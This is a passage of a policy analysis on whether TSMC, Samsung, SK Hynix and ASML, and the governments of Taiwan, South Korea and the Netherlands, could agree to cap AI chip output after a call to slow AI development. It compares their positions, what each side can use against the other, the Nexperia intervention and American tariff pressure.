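TSMC has less need of this protection if it acts alone, because deciding by itself to make fewer chips involves no agreement with a competitor. It would still have to explain the decision to its shareholders and to customers such as Nvidia, which could move some of their orders to Samsung or Intel.

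## Whether the companies and their governments differ, and who could decide

A legal order would protect a chipmaker from some of the lawsuits that a voluntary limit might bring, but only its government can issue one. The table compares each company with its government on four questions and dates the government statement, law or decision behind each comparison.

| Question | TSMC and Taiwan | Samsung and South Korea | SK Hynix and South Korea | ASML and the Netherlands |
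|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Unknown (December 2025) | Agree (September 2026) | Agree (September 2026) | Unknown (June 2026) |
| AI regulation | Unknown (December 2025) | Unknown (January 2026) | Unknown (January 2026) | Differ (June 2026) |
| Export controls | Agree (June 2025) | Agree (August 2025) | Agree (August 2025) | Agree (November 2026) |
| Raising chip output | Agree (January 2026) | Agree (June 2026) | Agree (June 2026) | Agree (March 2024) |

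The last row is about making more chips, which every company and government in the table wants. None of them is known to have published a position on an output cap.

Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025 that sets out principles such as safety and accountability. TSMC's AI policy covers only its own offices and factories, so there is little in it to compare with the law. The company and the government are close on export controls. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, about five years after TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

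Samsung and SK Hynix agree only loosely with the South Korean government on AI safety. The government wants fast development with working safeguards, and Samsung has signed pledges along those lines. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent SK Group, also wants speed, but he told lawmakers in April that the country must guard against AI's negative effects. Neither company has a known position on South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. In August 2025, the industry ministry sided with the companies on export controls affecting their Chinese factories.

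The one clear disagreement is in the Netherlands. ASML's Christophe Fouquet said in May 2026 that the EU should scrap or revamp its AI Act. A month later Aerdts, the state secretary for economic affairs, called the Act the most important framework for regulating AI (Aerdts, 2026, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). They are closer on what they want from AI, since Aerdts also hopes to make the country a leader in responsible AI innovation. ASML and the Dutch government both oppose the American MATCH Act.

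### Replies to the slowdown call

South Korea gave the fullest reply to Dario Amodei. On 16 September, four days after his essay, the deputy prime minister and science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote on social media that AI needs "speed responsibility", not speed control, according to the news site iNews24. He accepted that some of the risks are serious but said South Korea should not slow down. He argued that slowing down is a different matter for a country that is catching up than for one that is already ahead.

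At a seminar it held on 1 October, the National AI Strategy Committee favoured faster testing and control of AI over slower development, because South Korea is chasing the United States and China while competing with others for third place (박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*). Self-improving AI is part of what alarmed Amodei, but Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the South Korean AI developer Upstage, told the seminar that the country should acquire it first and consider slowing down afterwards.

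Five days later Bae told a parliamentary committee that Amodei's warnings were self-contradictory, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적*. Amodei could be right about the danger even if it is inconsistent of him to warn about models that Anthropic keeps building.

Bae's argument is strongest against a slowdown that South Korea undertakes alone. A cap that also held back the leading American developers might help a country that is behind. An employee of a South Korean AI developer told iNews24 in September that slower competition could let latecomers narrow the gap, but also feared that safety standards written by the leading developers would become a new barrier. The South Korean government would have to weigh any gain in AI against lost memory sales.

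Dutch politicians had begun asking about the danger before Amodei's essay. On 10 September a member of parliament, Stoffer, asked about Anthropic employees' warnings, including one that AI might wipe out humanity (Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer*). A senator then asked which authorities could investigate a threat from an AI system acting on its own, and stop it immediately if necessary (Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*). The senator also noted that in December 2024 the Dutch security services thought there was very little chance of AI taking control of people and harming national security, and asked whether the events of 2026 had changed their minds.

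*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments said within days of Amodei's essay that halting AI was not an option. Amodei had not asked for a halt, so their statements did not rule out milder measures. On 6 November the Dutch government responded to two reports on AI strategy. It summarised their shared message as a need to act now so that the Netherlands and Europe keep control of their own future (1848.nl, *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031*, 2026). One of the reports, which worries about Europe falling behind, imagines what might happen if its AI strategy is not ambitious enough.

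In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), a request ASML could hardly welcome. Endorsing his whole programme would have meant endorsing the sort of restriction that the Dutch government was fighting in Congress.

Taiwan's government does not seem to have replied publicly.

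### How a company can move its government

The companies' simplest source of influence is the money they bring in. Semiconductors made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, before the steepest rise in memory prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix together made operating profits of about 191 trillion won. If South Korea taxed all of that at its top corporate rate of 25%, it would collect about 48 trillion won for the quarter, or nearly 7% of the national budget originally planned for the whole year. Investment credits and profits taxed abroad make the actual tax bill smaller, but a cap on the companies' sales would still noticeably reduce government revenue.

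Taiwan depends heavily on one company. TSMC's 2025 revenue equalled about 14% of the island's GDP, and its shares made up around two-fifths of the stock market's value at the end of that year. ASML's revenue equalled about 3% of Dutch GDP. Revenue overstates a company's contribution to GDP, because some of it pays for imported parts, but the comparison suggests that a Dutch government could withstand a dispute with ASML more easily than a Taiwanese government could withstand one with TSMC.

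To set a cap, governments would also need information that the companies hold, including how many accelerators each factory can make and what customers have ordered. TSMC told investors on its October results call that it has a fairly clear view of its customers' product and production plans for several years ahead. Officials have no comparable view of their own. When the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers in 2021 for data on their inventories, orders and customers, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix supplied some of it but withheld details about individual customers.

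A company could use this advantage without openly opposing a cap. Suppose a government wants to cut output by 20% and bases the limit on the capacity a company reports. A company that can make 1 million accelerators but reports 1.25 million would get a limit of 1 million and cut nothing. Inspectors could check the claim against past shipments and the machines in the factory, but they would depend more on the company's word for new factories, which have no past shipments.

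A company can also threaten to invest elsewhere. In early 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, complained that Dutch plans to restrict skilled migration and international students would make hiring hard, and the company indicated that it might expand abroad. The government responded with a plan code-named Beethoven. On 28 March it announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport, education and the electricity grid around Eindhoven, and said it assumed ASML would keep its headquarters in the Netherlands. Less than a month later ASML signed a letter of intent with the city for a new site with room for 20,000 employees.

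The episode is good evidence that ASML can get ministers to spend money quickly, but weaker evidence that it could stop a cap, because the government was helping the company grow in a region that needed houses and trains anyway, and few voters objected. Moving abroad would also be a poor way to escape a cap that applied in other countries. Building abroad is already expensive for chipmakers. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points in the next few years.

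South Korea's companies have less need to threaten, because they plan with the state. A photograph published with Choi's report shows Lee Jae-yong and Chey at a meeting on 29 June 2026 at the presidential guest house, on what the government calls three mega-projects. A month later President Lee Jae-myung took the projects to the summit in San Francisco. His office lists both chairmen among the more than 230 guests, along with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and says he discussed investment in the projects with technology executives. It also announced chip supply and production partnerships between American and South Korean firms worth $950 billion over five years, according to KEI's *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*.

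This joint planning could matter more than lobbying, because the president announced the expansion himself, abroad and in front of the customers, and would find it harder to drop quietly than a minister who had merely tolerated it. Chey had already made the case to lawmakers in April, telling them that less than 5% of the country's data centres could be used for AI and that a gigawatt of suitable capacity would cost about $50 billion, Asia Business Daily reports. At that price, the 15 gigawatts that SK Group plans would cost $750 billion, and the data centres would be of little use without accelerators.

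ASML wants something similar in Europe. In a May 2026 opinion piece, Fouquet and six other chief executives asked for a forum with political leaders. If they get one, the companies will presumably hear about any proposed cap before the public does.

### How a government can overrule a company

Export licences are probably the quickest tool, and governments could use them to limit output as well as to choose buyers. If ASML could build 60 EUV machines a year and the Dutch government licensed only 40 in total for export, ASML would be unable to sell most of the other 20. Licences for sensitive goods generally apply to exports out of the EU, so a factory in Ireland could still buy one, but few factories in Europe need EUV machines. World trade rules restrict export quotas, so the Dutch government would have to defend this one as a security measure.

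Taiwan and South Korea also control what their companies take abroad. Taiwan tightened its industrial innovation law in 2025 so that officials can refuse large overseas investments on grounds such as national security. Taiwanese officials also want TSMC's foreign factories to stay two generations behind its factories at home. South Korea treats advanced memory processes as national core technologies, which companies may not transfer abroad without going through the government. A company that threatened to leave because of a cap might therefore need its government's permission to do so.

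Public shareholdings give governments limited power over these companies. A Taiwanese government fund has a seat on TSMC's board but too few shares to win a vote. South Korea's National Pension Service owns roughly 7–8% of both Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, but it invests for pensioners and would find it hard to justify a vote that cut their returns. It has also had a bad experience with political interference. In 2015 it backed a merger that strengthened Lee Jae-yong's control of Samsung, and a court later sent the former health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, to prison for pressing it to do so. The Dutch state has no comparable stake in ASML.

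Emergency powers give governments the most control over companies. In a shortage, South Korea's government can order companies to adjust what they produce, sell or export. It did this with face masks in 2020 and with urea, which diesel lorries need, in 2021. Taiwan's president can issue emergency decrees, though the legislature must approve them within ten days. The Dutch government has emergency powers under the Goods Availability Act of 1952. Governments mostly keep these powers to obtain more of something people urgently need. A minister who used them to make chips scarcer would have to persuade a court that preventing harm from AI was an emergency of the same kind.

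### What happened at Nexperia

The Dutch government first used the 1952 Act on 30 September 2025, against Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers buy by the billion. Ministers feared that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. The order allowed the company's ordinary work to continue, but for a year it let the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, block Nexperia from moving assets, changing its operations or replacing senior staff.

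In early October a court took more drastic action. At the request of Nexperia's European executives, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent manager. American officials had also been pressing the Dutch, telling them in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape restrictions on its parent company.

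China replied on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, so the Dutch government controlled the headquarters but not the supply. Honda cut car production in North America, and other manufacturers warned they might have to do the same. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff to ignore orders from the headquarters in Nijmegen, which stopped sending it wafers.

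China began allowing some exports again after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. The dispute over who ran the company continued, and in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into how Zhang had managed it and kept him suspended.

The Nexperia case shows that a Dutch minister can take charge of a chipmaker's major decisions very quickly. It did not test a cap, because Karremans wanted to keep production going and set no limit on how much Nexperia could make. He was also dealing with a foreign owner whom the company's own European managers distrusted. The managers of ASML, Europe's most valuable technology company, would presumably oppose a minister who imposed a cap.

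A government that interferes with one part of the chip supply chain gives every other government a reason to retaliate through the parts it controls. ASML depends on mirrors from Germany and light sources from California, so a Dutch cap that the United States opposed could provoke retaliation, much as the Dutch intervention at Nexperia did. If the United States and Germany had agreed to the cap, they would have no reason to retaliate.

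### American pressure

The United States can hurt both a company and its government, and has been doing so over chips for years. In September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that American factories make half the chips America needs. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said Taiwan would not agree to such a split. But in January 2026 Taiwan accepted a trade deal in which its companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States and its government promised to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. The general American tariff on Taiwanese goods fell to 15%.

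That deal rewards companies for adding capacity. While a Taiwanese company builds an American chip factory, it can import 2.5 times the factory's planned output without paying the special tariff on chips. Once the factory opens, the multiple falls to 1.5. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month without the tariff during construction and 30,000 afterwards. If a cap made the company cancel the plant, the company would also lose the exemption.

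South Korea agreed in 2025 to invest $350 billion in American industry, partly in return for a promise that its chips would face tariffs no worse than Taiwan's. When its legislature was slow to approve the deal, Trump threatened in January 2026 to raise tariffs on South Korean cars and other goods from 15% to 25%. Washington also has leverage over Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China through American equipment licences. The Netherlands currently faces the threat of the MATCH Act.

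All this currently weighs against a cap. Hsiao reports that Trump called the slowdown campaign a conspiracy that benefits China, so an ally that cut the supply of accelerators would be defying him on an issue he has taken up personally. If a later administration wanted a cap, it could use the same tariffs and licences to help secure one, just as American pressure helped secure the Dutch ban on EUV sales to China.

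However, American power also adds to demand for accelerators, because countries that want AI Washington can't switch off will want more of them. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export control decision. The Dutch government confirmed that all users lost access (Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts (Economische Zaken en Klimaat)*). Four days after the shutdown, State Secretary Aerdts told parliament that it was essential for the Netherlands to build up more AI capacity of its own. In South Korea, Ha Jung-woo, who had just become the government's AI policy chief, also warned of export control risks and promised to promote homegrown AI (The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026)).

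### Taiwan

TSMC is very unlikely to propose a cap on chip supply while C.C. Wei is still pursuing every opportunity to expand. A collapse in demand might change this, because Wei's great fear is overbuilding. If TSMC already had too many factories, it would lose little from a cap, and the cap would stop Samsung and Intel from adding more.

TSMC would probably be more likely to accept a cap if Taiwan's government wanted one. Many Taiwanese think the island is safer because the world depends on its factories, and they worry that the United States is drawing those factories away. Freezing every country's capacity at its present level would keep most advanced production in Taiwan, which gives Taiwan's government an unusual reason to want a freeze and is the best argument a Taiwanese minister could make for one at home. The freeze would have to cover plants under construction, however, and the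 US government would surely object to that.

Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and perhaps for its defence, so its government would be reckless to cut off Nvidia's supply against a US president's wishes, even if it sincerely feared AI.

If Taiwan's government wanted a cap on chip supply and TSMC didn't, the company could leave most of the arguing to its customers, because Nvidia and Apple would complain to the White House themselves. The government fund's seat on TSMC's board would do little to counter that. With American backing, though, the government could probably impose a cap over TSMC's objections, since the company has consistently obeyed rules that Washington supports. TSMC's opinion may therefore matter less in Taiwan than its size suggests, because both the company and the government have to consider what Washington wants.

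### South Korea

Samsung and SK Hynix would gain most from proposing a limit on supply during a glut, though few people would believe their motive was safety. In the slump of 2022 and 2023, a legal quota would have let memory makers cut output without fearing that a rival would keep its factories running. With memory scarce in late 2026, neither company has any reason to suggest a quota, and the price-fixing suits in the United States give both a reason not to.

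Seoul would have to want a cap before the companies could accept one at its request. The government takes AI safety seriously in other ways. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* notes that it has set up an AI safety institute, and its science ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic that includes adversarial tests of AI agents (Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*). A writer in The Korea Times looks to South Korea for leadership on restraint because the United States and China are deadlocked. Samsung has gone along with a public request from Seoul before, when it signed the 2024 pledges.

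The best argument for South Korea's consent is that two South Korean companies make about four-fifths of the world's HBM and nobody could replace them quickly, so a South Korean quota would limit accelerators almost everywhere. Because the quota would apply to memory, South Korean companies could also collect much of the higher price. If buyers would pay more for a smaller supply, few governments could restrain AI at so little cost to themselves.

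Bae has already made much of the case against limiting chip supply. South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and its president has promised more memory to American customers. Unless the United States joined in the limits, Micron would expand as fast as it could. Some experts also doubt that safety requires less hardware. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, told iNews24 that research into keeping AI under control needs more computing capacity, and that a slowdown might even raise demand for South Korean memory.

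If Seoul changed its mind, resistance from Samsung and SK Hynix would be harder to overcome than company resistance in Taiwan or the Netherlands. The two companies supply a large share of South Korea's tax revenue, and the government has tied its own reputation to their growth. It would still have some leverage, because a factory cluster on the scale of Yongin needs power lines, water and permits, but withholding those would wreck the government's own mega-project. Unless demand collapses or Washington changes course, Samsung and SK Hynix could probably prevent South Korea from consenting, though they don't need to while the government holds its current position.

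### The Netherlands

If ASML proposed a cap, it would contradict Fouquet's promise to keep the company from becoming a bottleneck. He might still prefer a worldwide cap near ASML's present capacity if the alternative were the MATCH Act, which would take away Chinese customers without limiting capacity. ASML already can't meet demand, so the cap would restrict its growth, but it could still sell to China. Nothing Fouquet has said suggests that he would make this trade, and the Act's American sponsors would not offer it.

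Acceptance of a cap is more likely in the Netherlands than in Taiwan or South Korea, provided the cap has strong support abroad. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and ASML has accepted this. Aerdts told parliament in June that dependence on the United States does not prevent the Netherlands and the EU from regulating AI. The Dutch government has also said it wants international partnerships to address the risks of AI development, as well as partnerships that help its own AI industry grow.

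But ministers have not set a condition that would trigger a cap. In June a parliamentary committee asked at what point the government would stop AI development if AI became smarter than people. Aerdts answered that the AI Act does not prohibit AI development at any point, though the EU can adjust the Act's risk categories as AI changes. The Dutch government has said that new international agreements on military AI work only if the states developing the most advanced systems take part. If it applied the same test to a cap, the United States and probably China would have to take part.

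China's position on slowing AI development is not fully settled. Its foreign ministry accused American companies of fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down, but the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party (White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Fear of losing control of AI might one day give the party its own reasons to limit it.

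If ASML resisted, it could point to 2024, when the Dutch government committed €2.5 billion within weeks of a hint that the company might expand abroad. It could also argue that the state cannot run an EUV business without the engineers who understand the machines, so ministers need its willing cooperation. This dependence is the strongest reason to think ASML could block a cap.

The EUV export restrictions are the better precedent, because the government wanted to restrict ASML's sales, whereas in 2024 it was being asked for help. With American pressure behind it and a security reason to act, the Dutch government stopped a sale that ASML had already made. Like any large company facing a new law, ASML could delay a cap, loosen it or make it more expensive for the state, but it could probably prevent one altogether only if the Dutch government were acting alone.
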